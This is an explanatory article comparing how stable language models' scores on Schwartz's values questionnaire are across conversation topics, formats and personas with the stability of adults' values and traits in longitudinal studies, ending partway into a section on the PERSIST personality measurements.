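# How stable are the values of language models compared with those of adult humans?

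## What do rank-order and mean-level stability measure?

Psychologists define values as the broad goals that people consider important in their lives, such as security, independence or the welfare of others. To measure how stable these values are, they give the same people the same questionnaire twice, often years apart, and calculate stability coefficients by comparing the two sets of answers. Since 2023, researchers have given these questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and calculated the same coefficients from the models' answers.

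A language model's answers to a values questionnaire can change with the conversation that comes before it, even though the model's weights stay fixed. The weights are the numbers the model uses to calculate its answers, and its developer adjusts them during training but not after release. An adult's brain, by contrast, is always changing. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) gave a values questionnaire to a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT, after short conversations about chess, history, grammar, a poem or a joke. The model's scores on all ten values in the questionnaire shifted with the topic, although these topics have little to do with people's values.

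A group of people can all grow more cautious with age while keeping the same order from most to least cautious. This shift lowers mean-level stability, which measures whether the group's average stays the same, but not rank-order stability, which measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another.

### Ten values in a circle

The ten values come from a theory by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. An attitude concerns a particular thing, such as a tax or a neighbour, whereas a value such as honesty can matter at work, in sport and among strangers. According to the theory, people everywhere recognise the same ten values but differ in which they put first.

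Schwartz derives the ten values from three requirements of human life: individuals must meet their bodily needs, people must coordinate with one another, and groups must survive. Conformity, for example, follows from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others and disrupt the group.

| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
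| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often deals with | Self-transcendence |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
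| Achievement | Success through competence that others recognise | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, on which self-direction, in the bottom row, is next to universalism, in the top row. (Tradition and conformity share one slice of the circle because both subordinate the self to what others expect.) Neighbouring values rest on similar motives, and opposite values conflict. Pursuing success often brings power too, and may get in the way of helping a friend. Schwartz reports evidence for this arrangement in samples from 67 countries. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz,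 2021) treats the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many slices as they find useful. A later version of the theory has 19 values, but Kovač and colleagues used the earlier ten.

The circle also suggests what a genuine change of values should look like. If a person comes to care more about novelty, the theory predicts that stimulation will rise, self-direction will hold steady or rise with it, and tradition and security will fall. Changes in scores that don't follow the circle look more like noise.

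### From forty portraits to ten scores

Schwartz and colleagues wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure the ten values. Its 40-item version is called the PVQ-40. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two. For example, one of the items for power begins "It is important to him to be rich" and adds that he wants a lot of money and expensive things. Respondents choose one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", to show how similar they are to this person. Schwartz (2003) explains in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* that the portraits convey a person's values without naming values as the topic, which makes the task manageable even for people with little schooling. Most respondents finish the 40 items in four to eight minutes.

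To score the questionnaire, the researcher first turns the six possible answers into numbers, usually from 1 for "not like me at all" to 6 for "very much like me", the coding that GESIS recommends for the 21-item version. The researcher then subtracts the respondent's average rating over all the items from each rating. Finally, the researcher averages the adjusted ratings on each value's items to get the score for that value. Suppose a woman's 40 ratings average 4.2 and she gives the three power portraits 3, 2 and 4. Her adjusted ratings are −1.2, −2.2 and −0.2, so her score for power is −1.2. Her scores on all ten values make up her value profile.

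The subtraction corrects for differences in how people use answer scales. Some respondents rate nearly every portrait as rather like themselves, and others keep to the middle of the scale. If a second woman gave every portrait exactly one point more than the first, the two would have identical profiles. Schwartz wants that result because behaviour depends on how a person trades one value off against another. Each respondent's 40 adjusted ratings add up to zero, so one value can go up only if another goes down, and someone who came to care more about everything by the same amount would show no change.

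People also give different answers when they retake a questionnaire, even if nothing has happened to them in between. Schwartz cites two studies in which students retook the portrait questionnaire. The correlations between first and second scores ranged from 0.66 for self-direction to 0.88 for security after two weeks in Israel, and from 0.62 for benevolence to 0.82 for achievement after six weeks in Germany. Few students can have changed their values in two weeks, so measurement error is probably the main reason the correlations are below 1. A correlation of 0.7 over several years may therefore reflect little real change.

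### Averages, orders and rankings

Mean-level change is the change in a group's average score on a value between two measurements. Researchers often express it as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average:

*d* = (second average − first average) / pooled standard deviation

Rank-order stability concerns who stands above whom. The researcher lines people up by their score on one value, lines them up again at the second measurement, and correlates the two orders. The usual coefficient for orders is Spearman's:

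ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of people, D is the difference between a person's two ranks, and Σ means that one adds up the squares of those differences over everyone. The result is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses, and about 0 if the second order has nothing to do with the first. (The formula assumes that no two people tie. With ties, one computes an ordinary Pearson correlation on the ranks, which without ties gives exactly the same answer.)

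Four people and one value, say benevolence, are enough to show that the average and the order can come apart completely.

| | First measurement | Everyone rises by 0.6 | The order reverses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Bruno | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Carla | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Dario | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Spearman correlation with the first measurement | | 1 | −1 |

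When everyone's score rises by 0.6, the average goes from 0.25 to 0.85. The standard deviation is about 0.65, so *d* is about 0.93, which is large by the standards of psychology. But Anna is still first and Dario still last, every D is zero, and ρ is 1. (Since the scores are relative, all four must have dropped on some other value.) In the last column, the order of the four people is reversed. The rank differences are 3, 1, 1 and 3, their squares add up to 20, and ρ = 1 − 120/60 = −1, but the average is unchanged. Kovač and colleagues make the same point in the 2023 study with a population in which benevolence rises in half the people and falls in the other half, a drastic change that does not show in the average.

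If only Anna and Bruno change places, ρ is 0.8. For comparison, the average correlation across the ten values was 0.66 in a group that psychologists followed from age 20 to 28.

Rank-order stability ignores the distances between scores, so both high and low coefficients can mislead. If the four scores shrank to 0.10, 0.05, 0 and −0.05, the four people would barely differ in benevolence, but ρ would still be 1. A little noise at the next measurement would then be enough to reorder them and bring ρ close to zero, even though nobody had changed more than slightly. A low coefficient can therefore mean either that individuals changed a great deal or that they hardly differed to begin with.

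Ipsative stability measures how consistent the order of one person's values is over time, without comparing that person to others. The researcher ranks the person's ten values from most to least important at each of two measurements, then correlates the two rankings. The formula is the same, but *n* is now 10, the number of values. Suppose Anna's first ranking is benevolence, universalism, self-direction, security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition, power. If only benevolence and universalism later swap places, her coefficient is 0.99, but if only benevolence and power swap, it is 0.02. Studies of groups usually report the average of these coefficients across individuals.

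High ipsative stability does not guarantee high rank-order stability. Anna, Bruno, Carla and Dario might all put benevolence first and power last at both measurements. Each would look steady, but which of them valued benevolence most could still change. Something close to this is quite likely in practice, because people's rankings resemble one another. Schwartz describes a high level of agreement, across more than 60 countries, on the average order of the ten values. The rankings of two strangers will therefore tend to correlate above zero, so an ipsative coefficient of 0.5 is less impressive than it sounds.

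It therefore helps to know which of these measures a claim about stable values is based on. In 2023, Kovač and colleagues compared six models on all three, presenting the questions in different textual formats such as chat or computer code. A different model was the most stable on each measure.

### From people to models

A language model processes text in small pieces, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far, called the context, to calculate a probability for every piece that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The weights are the fixed numbers in that calculation. The context includes instructions, the earlier conversation and the question. Sampling means that the software picks the next piece at random according to the probabilities, so the same context can lead to different replies. A persona is a character or person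 that someone instructs the model to play, for example with "You are Gandalf from J. R. R. Tolkien's Middle-earth legendarium."

These definitions help explain why the answers shift. Fixed weights determine how a given context leads to probabilities. A chat about chess and a chat about a poem are different contexts, so the probabilities can differ after each even though the weights are the same.

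In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) applied the human design to 21 models, replacing points in time with contexts and people with personas. The researchers instruct a model to play a persona, such as Gandalf, and instruct a second copy of the model to simulate a human using a chatbot. They write the simulated human's opening message to set the topic ("Tell me a joke", or the chess move "1. e4") and let the two copies exchange three messages. Then they insert one item of the PVQ-40 as the simulated human's last message and record the answer. They ask each of the 40 items separately, after the same conversation, so that no answer can influence another.

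At this last step there is no sampling. The six answers carry the letters A to F, in shuffled order, and the researchers take whichever letter has the highest probability. Scoring follows the human manual, with the subtraction of the average. (The paper gives the codes as running from 1 to 5, presumably a slip, since there are six answers.)

The researchers repeated this for five topics and for every persona in a population, either 60 characters from Tolkien or 50 well-known people such as Marilyn Monroe and Nelson Mandela. Each persona therefore has five value profiles, compared with two for a person in a two-wave human study. For each value, the researchers ranked the personas after each topic, correlated the rankings for all ten pairs of topics, and averaged the correlations over the pairs and the ten values. They repeated the procedure five times to reduce the effect of chance, so one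 model playing the Tolkien characters answers 60,000 questions.

In humans, rank-order stability measures whether Jack, who values tradition more than Jane does, still does so years later. The Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, a public ranking of models by the same research group, tests whether a simulated Joan of Arc is more attached to tradition than a simulated Elvis, and whether she still is after a game of chess. A game of chess may not be a fair substitute for years of life, and Kovač and colleagues themselves think the comparison favours the models.

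A model answering without personas is a single respondent, so it has no rank order among people. Researchers can still compare its average scores between contexts and check whether it ranks the ten values in the same order. To get many measurements from one model, Kovač and colleagues repeat the questionnaire with about 50 different shuffles of the answer options and treat each shuffle somewhat like a participant. This is reasonable for averages and rankings, but Cohen's *d* then divides by the spread between shuffles, which may be much narrower than the spread between people and so make *d* larger.

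The 2023 study also reports a rank-order coefficient across the shuffles, but this coefficient is harder to interpret. It shows whether the shuffle that produced the highest benevolence score after one topic did so again after another, and there is no reason to expect any one shuffle to produce consistently higher scores than the others. A model that gave nearly the same scores under all 50 shuffles would be stable in the ordinary sense, yet its coefficient could be close to zero.

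## How stable are adults' values and personality traits over the years?

Kovač and colleagues take their adult benchmark, a rank-order correlation of 0.66 between the ages of 20 and 28, from *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016). Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave the Portrait Values Questionnaire to 270 young Italians three times, at four-year intervals. Averaged over the ten values, the correlation was 0.69 between the first and second rounds and 0.77 between the second and third. The 0.66 is lower than both, so it can't be their average and is almost certainly the correlation between the first and last rounds, eight years apart.

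To picture what 0.66 means, pick two of these young adults at random and note which of them cares more about tradition. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the same person is still ahead at the later measurement is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. With *r* = 0 the chance is 50%, a coin toss. With *r* = 0.66 it is 73%, so roughly one pair in four changes places over the eight years.

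The correlation of 0.66 between people's values at 20 and at 28 is higher than it would be if values simply drifted. If people's positions at 20 affected their positions at 28 only through their positions at 24, the eight-year correlation would be the product of the two four-year correlations, 0.69 × 0.77 = 0.53. The higher figure means that people whose answers had shifted by 24 tended to shift part of the way back. Some of them had probably not changed their values and only answered a little differently that day.

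### From one year to twelve

The most detailed evidence on adults of all ages comes from a Dutch internet panel. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 panel members, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. The members rated the importance of items such as "an exciting life" and "national security" from the Rokeach Value Survey, which is older than Schwartz's questionnaire. The researchers sorted 27 of the items into nine of Schwartz's ten values, leaving out tradition.

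Average correlations were 0.53 and 0.55 for surveys one year apart, 0.53 and 0.54 for surveys two years apart, and just under 0.53 for both pairs of surveys three years apart. Over the full twelve years the average was 0.44, with power the least stable value (0.38) and self-direction the most stable (0.48). So most of the drop happens within the first year, and the next eleven years lower the correlation by only another 0.1. If the changes in each interval had been independent of earlier ones, the twelve-year correlation would be the product of the six correlations between neighbouring surveys, which is 0.02.

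Surprisingly, the Dutch coefficient after one year is lower than the Italian one after eight, even though the Dutch panel members were 50 years old on average when the study began. The most likely reason is that the questionnaires differed. Leijen and colleagues had to build their scales from items that Rokeach wrote for another purpose, and they measured two of the nine values with only one item each. The number of items can't be the whole explanation, since stimulation, measured with one item, was about as stable as benevolence, measured with five. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two studies may therefore come from the questionnaires rather than the people. The Italian figures are the closest match for comparison with a model that answers the PVQ-40.

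*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analyses two German panels that cover longer periods. One covers 242 peace activists and sympathisers, most of them highly educated, from an average age of 28 in 1999 to 46 in 2017. The other is a representative household panel, from which the paper uses 7,833 people whose average age was 21 in 1990 and 45 in 2016. Both questionnaires were short, so the researchers combined the items into the four higher-order groups of values. They report correlations only between consecutive surveys, not across the full 18 or 26 years. Among the activists, the correlations over three and a half years averaged about 0.61 and ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

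The household panel shows the effects of both age and interval. How people ranked relative to one another on their values changed less over four years in their forties than over two years in their early twenties. Averaged over the four groups of values, the correlation was about 0.45 both over the two years from age 21 to 23 and over the nine years from 26 to 35. Over four years, it was 0.58 from age 35 to 39 and 0.64 from 42 to 46.

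Leijen and colleagues found a similar pattern across generations. Over twelve years, the average correlation was 0.34 for Millennials (about 21 at the start), 0.43 for Generation X (about 37), 0.47 for baby boomers (about 54) and 0.40 for the generation born before the end of the Second World War (about 68). The drop in the oldest group may be real, but the researchers suggest that older respondents may have had more trouble with the questions. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 106 Millennials and 285 people in the oldest group. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and describe their value priorities as highly stable. They also report a decline in stability with age, but only for women's conservation values, whose stability peaked at age 50.

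Among teenagers, by contrast, *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid to late adolescence* reports three-year correlations between 0.30 and 0.56, depending on the value. For children between 10 and 12, Kovač and colleagues also use a benchmark of 0.57 from a two-year study of 382 pupils.

The mix of people in a sample also affects the correlation. Hedonism had a twelve-year correlation of 0.43 in the whole Dutch sample, but only 0.30 among Millennials, 0.35 in the oldest generation and 0.39 among baby boomers. Younger people valued pleasure more than older people in both 2008 and 2020, and this lasting gap between generations raises the correlation for the whole sample.

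### Important values last longer

An average over ten values also hides a difference between the values a person cares about and the rest. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,875 Australians, whose average age was 54, in 2017 and again in 2019. Participants saw 21 sets of five values and picked the most and least important value in each set. The two-year correlations for 20 narrowly defined values averaged 0.55, ranging from 0.42 for "face" (protecting one's public image) to 0.75 for concern for animals.

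The researchers then calculated quantile correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores are related around a chosen point in the distribution, such as among high scorers. For power over resources, the ordinary correlation was 0.57, but the quantile correlation was 0.25 around the 20th percentile and 0.92 around the 80th. People who valued wealth highly in 2017 mostly kept their rank, while those who valued it little often changed rank. Most of the 20 values followed this pattern. Benevolence and security were the main exceptions, perhaps because nearly everyone is under social pressure to honour them.

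Lake and colleagues think that acting on a value strengthens it, which makes important values harder to change. Respondents may instead know their top priorities and answer almost at random about the others. The researchers reply that stability would then drop sharply just below the top priorities, but for most values it declined gradually. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since people's certainty about their priorities may also decline gradually. Either way, a correlation of 0.55 understates how firmly people hold their most important values.

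### The order of one person's values

There is less evidence on ipsative stability, the consistency of a person's own ranking of values. Leijen and colleagues correlated each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61 and the median was 0.70. A quarter of the sample scored below 0.47 and another quarter above 0.84, so the typical person was fairly steady while a minority changed a lot. The lowest correlation was −0.97, an almost complete reversal, but misreading the answer scale in one of the two years would produce the same result and seems at least as likely as a real change in values. Millennials averaged 0.48 and baby boomers 0.64.

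In the Italian study, three-quarters of respondents had coefficients above 0.45 over the first four years and above 0.61 over the next four. Kovač and colleagues use 0.59 as the ipsative benchmark for ages 20 to 28.

Part of this consistency comes from the ranking that most people share. In the study of mid to late adolescence, the average stability of the teenagers' profiles over three years was 0.66, but only 0.45 for the ways in which each profile differed from the group's average. Removing the shared part would presumably lower the adult figures too.

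### Which values rise and which fall

Leijen and colleagues measured mean-level change by fitting a straight line to each value's scores over the seven surveys, allowing the slope to differ between generations. Multiplying the slopes by twelve gives the change over the whole study, in points on a seven-point scale. The figures below are for women without a college or university education, the reference group in the model. Hedonism, achievement and conformity are missing because they didn't change significantly in any generation.

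| Value | Millennials (about 21 in 2008) | Generation X (about 37) | Baby boomers (about 54) | Oldest generation (about 68) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | +0.36 | +0.17 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Universalism | +0.20 | +0.12 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Self-direction | +0.20 | +0.11 | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Benevolence | +0.14 | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Power | −0.43 | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Stimulation | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.17 | +0.10 |

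Most of the change happens early in adulthood. The importance people placed on stimulation fell by more than half a point among those in their twenties and early thirties, a third as much among baby boomers, and not at all in the oldest generation.

In the German household panel, the changes between the ages of 21 and 45 were larger relative to the differences between people. Among respondents without higher education, openness to change and self-enhancement each fell by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, conservation rose by nearly 0.6 and self-transcendence by 0.3. The wording of the items explains some of this. The conservation score comes from two items, a happy partnership and having children, and one of the two items for openness is travelling to see the world. People in their forties are likely to rate these differently than they did at 21, perhaps because they have started families.

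The peace activists answered questions closer to Schwartz's, with items on social order, politeness and respect for tradition measuring conservation. Their conservation scores also rose, from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale, or nearly 0.4 of a standard deviation in 18 years. Self-transcendence rose by 0.22 points and self-enhancement fell by 0.20. Openness to change fell in the activists' thirties and returned to its starting level by their mid-forties, which could not have been detected in a study of only a few years.

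Conservation and self-transcendence became more important to the young Italians, as they did to the Germans. The Italians differed from the Germans in that power also became more important to them and openness to change stayed level. Achievement became less important to the Italians. Across the studies, the most consistent result is a rise in values concerned with safety and order. A decline in values concerned with excitement and status is common but not universal.

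In *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025) compared people of different ages instead of following the same people, using 80,814 adults' answers to an online quiz that matched them with *Star Wars* characters. They too found more concern with security at older ages, but they warn that broad categories can hide opposite trends. For example, their two security items are about being organised and having a stable government, and answers to the two were only weakly related, so a person may well come to care more about one and less about the other.

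### Age or generation?

Political scientists such as Ronald Inglehart hold that people form their values in youth and then largely keep them. On this view, a society's values change mainly because younger generations replace older ones. Psychologists who study the lifespan reply that parenthood, migration, illness and ageing keep changing people's priorities. A survey taken at one time can't show which view is right. If 60-year-olds care less about excitement than 20-year-olds, they may have lost interest as they aged, or they may have cared little about it even when they were young.

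Following the same people over time helps to separate the effects of age, generation and historical events, but it can't separate them completely, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the year of birth. Researchers still have to make an assumption about at least one of the three effects. Two analyses of the same Dutch panel show how much the conclusions depend on that assumption. Leijen and colleagues included only people who answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of the original respondents. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, included 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, whether or not they had completed every survey. The two teams found broadly similar changes within individuals, but Leijen and colleagues attribute most of the differences between older and younger people to generation, while Smallenbroek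 and Stanciu attribute them mostly to age.

The changes within individuals were small in the larger sample. Universalism rose by 0.021 of a standard deviation per year, and stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015, which over eleven years amounts to a rise of 0.23 and falls of about 0.17. Self-direction, which rose among younger people in the analysis by Leijen and colleagues, didn't change on average in this sample. The two teams built their self-direction scales from different items, so they may not have measured quite the same thing.

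In a New Zealand study, Milfont and colleagues found that older adults put more emphasis on conservation values than younger adults did. But according to Smallenbroek and Stanciu's summary of the same study, individuals became slightly less conservative over its three years. Predicting individual change from the age differences would therefore have given the wrong direction, at least for that period.

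Some of the disagreement is about what should count as stability. Smallenbroek and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that rank-order stability was high among the activists, but still conclude that adult values are not stable, because all four groups of values showed a significant trend and about 45% of the variation in scores lay within individuals rather than between them. The trends are real, but the 45% is weaker evidence because it includes temporary fluctuations and careless answers as well as lasting change. By the researchers' own calculation, individual differences in steady trends accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the variation. An activist's scores went up and down a good deal from survey to survey, but most of that movement was not part of a steady trend.

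### Opposed values move in opposite directions

In *The structure of intraindividual value change*, Bardi and colleagues tested whether changes in people's value scores follow Schwartz's circle, which they should not do if they are only noise. The four longitudinal studies differed in country, language, questionnaire and interval. When one value became more important to a person, compatible values tended to rise slightly and conflicting values to fall.

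Part of this result comes from the scoring method, since one value's score can rise only if another falls. If the ten values were otherwise unrelated, the changes in any two of them would correlate at about −0.11 (−1/9). But this effect is the same for every pair, so it can't explain why neighbours on the circle rise together or why the falls are concentrated on the opposite side. Vecchione and colleagues found the same circular pattern in the changes of the young Italians, which is good evidence that at least some of those changes reflect a real reordering of priorities.

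The values of Dutch Millennials changed mostly as the theory predicts. Security rose as stimulation fell, and power fell as universalism and benevolence rose. But self-direction also rose, although it is next to stimulation on the circle and opposite security. People in their twenties may want less excitement and more independence at the same time.

### Personality traits

Personality traits describe how people usually behave, think and feel, while values describe what they consider important. Most research on traits uses the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality (or neuroticism) and openness. According to research reviewed by Lake and colleagues, traits, much like values, become more stable during adolescence and remain relatively stable in adulthood. Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe a theory of personality development in which rank-order stability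 rises with age until about 60, then levels off or declines.

In the Australian survey, however, traits were clearly more stable than values. Lake and colleagues gave 2,424 of the participants a trait questionnaire in both years, and the two-year correlations for 15 components of the Big Five averaged 0.75, compared with 0.55 for values. Sociability reached 0.83. The gap disappeared around the 80th percentile, where the averages were 0.77 for values and 0.74 for traits. The questionnaires may explain some of the overall gap, since each trait score came from four ratings, while the value scores came from repeated choices among single items.

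Personality scores also correlated less over a longer interval among medical students. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports average correlations for their Big Five scores of 0.68 from the first to the third year of study, 0.69 from the third to the sixth, and 0.56 from the first to the sixth. As with the Italians, the correlation over the full period is lower than either of the other two but higher than their product, 0.47. A group's average on a trait can change a lot while its members partly keep their order. The students' average agreeableness rose by 0.72 of a standard deviation between the first and sixth years, while the correlation between their scores in those years was 0.50.

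Studies that span most of a lifetime are rare. The psychologist Kelly tested engaged couples in the 1930s and again about twenty years later, and found that their values were not perfectly stable (Replication Index, *Personality over time*, 2021). Damian, Spengler and colleagues (*Sixteen going on sixty six*, 2019) compared the traits of 1,795 Americans in high school with the same people's traits 50 years later. The average rank-order correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. At 0.23, two people have a 57% chance of keeping their order on a trait, compared with 50% if their earlier and later scores were unrelated. The correlation would probably be higher over 50 years starting at age 30, because people's positions relative to one another are still changing quickly in adolescence.

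The table below lists the human benchmarks. The rank-order figures are averages over values or traits, and the percentages come from the earlier formula for how often two people keep their order. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite the six-week figure from earlier research.

| Interval | People | Rank-order correlation | Chance that a pair keeps its order | Ipsative correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
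| **Values** | | | | |
| 6 weeks | Earlier research cited by Smallenbroek and Stanciu | 0.75 | 77% | – |
| 1 year | Dutch aged 16 and over (Leijen and colleagues) | 0.54 | 68% | – |
| 2 years | Australians, average age 54 (Lake and colleagues) | 0.55 | 69% | – |
| 3.5 years | German activists, between 28 and 46 (Smallenbroek and colleagues) | 0.61 | 71% | – |
| 4 years | Germans, 42 to 46 (Smallenbroek and colleagues) | 0.64 | 72% | – |
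| 4 years | Italians, 20 to 24 (Vecchione and colleagues) | 0.69 | 74% | – |
| 4 years | Italians, 24 to 28 (Vecchione and colleagues) | 0.77 | 78% | – |
| 8 years | Italians, 20 to 28 (as used by Kovač and colleagues) | 0.66 | 73% | 0.59 |
| 9 years | Germans, 26 to 35 (Smallenbroek and colleagues) | 0.45 | 65% | – |
| 12 years | Dutch aged 16 and over (Leijen and colleagues) | 0.44 | 65% | 0.61 |
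| **Traits** | | | | |
| 2 years | Australians, average age 53 (Lake and colleagues) | 0.75 | 77% | – |
| Year 1 to year 6 | Medical students | 0.56 | 69% | – |
| 50 years | Americans, from high school (Damian and colleagues) | 0.23 | 57% | – |

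## How far do a model's average scores move when the context changes?

Between the ages of 20 and 28, the young Italians' average score for conformity rose by 0.53 of a standard deviation, the largest change in any of their ten values. When Kovač and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire as C++ code in 2023, GPT-3.5's average score for power rose by 5.86 standard deviations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the standard deviation for the Italians measures the spread between people, while the one for GPT-3.5 measures the spread between shuffled answer orders. Figures like these led to the claim that a trivial change of context changes a model's values more than years of life change a person's.

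### Chess, C++ and gospel

The researchers had GPT-4 play the human user in the conversations about chess and the other four topics, and the two models exchanged five messages after the opening one. In a second experiment, they varied the format, presenting each item as a chat message, a LaTeX document, a configuration file, or a piece of Python or C++ code. The Python version listed the lettered answers and stopped partway through the line that selects one, and GPT-3.5 filled in the letter. In a third experiment, they put the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article about classical music, gospel, heavy metal, hip-hop, jazz or reggae in front of each item.

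The researchers always took the model's most likely answer, so the 50 runs in one context differ only because the order of the answer options affects the model's choice.

For each value, an analysis of variance compared the differences between contexts with the spread of the 50 runs within each context. Because testing ten values raises the chance of a false positive, the researchers lowered the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. Changing the format shifted all ten values significantly, as changing the topic did. The Wikipedia paragraphs significantly shifted every value except power. The Big Five traits also shifted, but less than the values.

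Kovač and colleagues' description of these contexts as unrelated to values is only partly convincing, because one of them is a paragraph on gospel, and church music has an obvious connection with tradition. After that paragraph, the score for tradition was 2.89 standard deviations higher than after the one on heavy metal, and the score for stimulation was 2.20 standard deviations lower than after the one on hip-hop.

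Comparing formats is a cleaner test because the question stays the same. In C++, self-direction was 5.31 standard deviations lower than in chat, benevolence 4.00 lower and universalism 3.58 lower, while achievement was 2.32 higher. The code may have brought out different priorities, but GPT-3.5 may also have answered the C++ version partly at random, which would pull every value towards a middling score, lowering high scores and raising low ones. Chat models usually score high on benevolence and universalism and low on power, so the shifts look roughly like what random answers would produce.

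### Beside eight years of growing up

Kovač and colleagues compare these shifts with two studies that followed young people over time and two experiments that tried to change people's values. In one experiment, Döring and Hillbrink (2015) showed teenagers a 33-minute film of adventure and nature scenes. In the other, participants read that people are kinder than most of us think, and benevolence rose by 0.53 standard deviations. It is unclear how long such effects last.

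| Change | Largest shift in one value (*d*) | Average size of *d* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children, from age 10 to 12 | 0.30 (self-direction) | 0.14 |
| Teenagers, after the film | 0.52 (conformity) | 0.20 |
| Italians, from age 20 to 28 | 0.53 (conformity) | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5, between Wikipedia paragraphs | 2.89 (tradition) | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5, between conversation topics | 4.33 (universalism) | 1.4 |
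| GPT-3.5, between formats | 5.86 (power) | 1.4 |

Each average is the mean size of the change, regardless of direction, across all ten values and, for GPT-3.5, across every pair of contexts. The figure for topics is approximate because the paper prints the same number for universalism and self-direction in half of the topic comparisons, which is probably a copying error.

The comparison also includes Swedish soldiers whom Sundberg (2016) tested before and after six months in Afghanistan, but only for rank-order and ipsative stability. Those correlations averaged 0.82 and 0.75, so the soldiers' order relative to one another and the order of each soldier's priorities changed little over the deployment. Their average scores may still have moved, but Kovač and colleagues give no figure for that.

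The average change in GPT-3.5's values between formats was six times as large as that in the Italians' values over eight years, but part of that gap comes from the difference in units.

Another experiment in the same paper lets us roughly convert these shifts into points on the six-point answer scale. The researchers told each model to hold particular values and recorded how much its scores varied with the order of the options. For GPT-3.5 the standard deviation works out at about 0.47 points, so its average shift between formats was about 0.65 points. If people's scores on a value have a standard deviation of, say, 0.8 points, the Italians' average change was just under 0.2 points. On these assumptions, GPT-3.5's scores moved three or four times as far as the Italians', rather than six.

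The choice of unit matters even more when comparing models with one another. Across the five formats, the average *d* for six models was:

| Model | Average size of *d* between formats |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAssistant | 0.38 |
| Zephyr | 0.43 |
| Llama 2, 70B (tuned by Upstage) | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 0.95 |
| Llama, 65B (tuned by Upstage) | 0.97 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 version | 1.4 |

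OpenAssistant's average shift was about 0.5 points, not far below the 0.65 of the March version of GPT-3.5. It looks nearly four times as stable when measured by *d* because its answers depended much more on the order of the options, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. A model that always chose option A would have a *d* close to zero, because its scores would scatter in the same way in every context. Kovač and colleagues knew of this problem and compared only models that could follow instructions about values to some extent.

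*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* concludes that a model resembles a "superposition of perspectives" more than an individual. The evidence for this from average scores is strong for GPT-3.5, whose shifts are large in any reasonable unit, and weaker for the other models.

### Significant shifts can be small

A significance test shows whether a difference is larger than chance would easily produce. It doesn't show whether the difference is large. For two contexts with *n* runs each, the test statistic is

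*t* = *d* × √(*n*/2)

With 50 runs per context, *t* is five times *d*. The threshold of 0.005 requires a *t* of about 2.9, so any *d* above roughly 0.57 is significant. With 5,000 runs per context, a *d* of 0.06 would be enough, so the same tiny shift can be significant or not depending on the number of runs.

Power was the only value that the Wikipedia paragraphs didn't shift significantly, but its score still differed by 0.60 of a standard deviation between the hip-hop and jazz paragraphs. That is a larger *d* than any the Italians showed in eight years.

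### Two million answers about personality

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and 50 runs are few by later standards. For *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues used a method they call PERSIST to collect more than two million answers from 25 open models, whose weights anyone can download. These models ranged in size from about a billion weights to 685 billion. Some experiments also included two of Anthropic's Claude models.

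PERSIST measures personality traits, not values. The models rated 44 statements from a Big Five questionnaire and 27 from one on manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The main measure is the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same statement across up to 250 runs.

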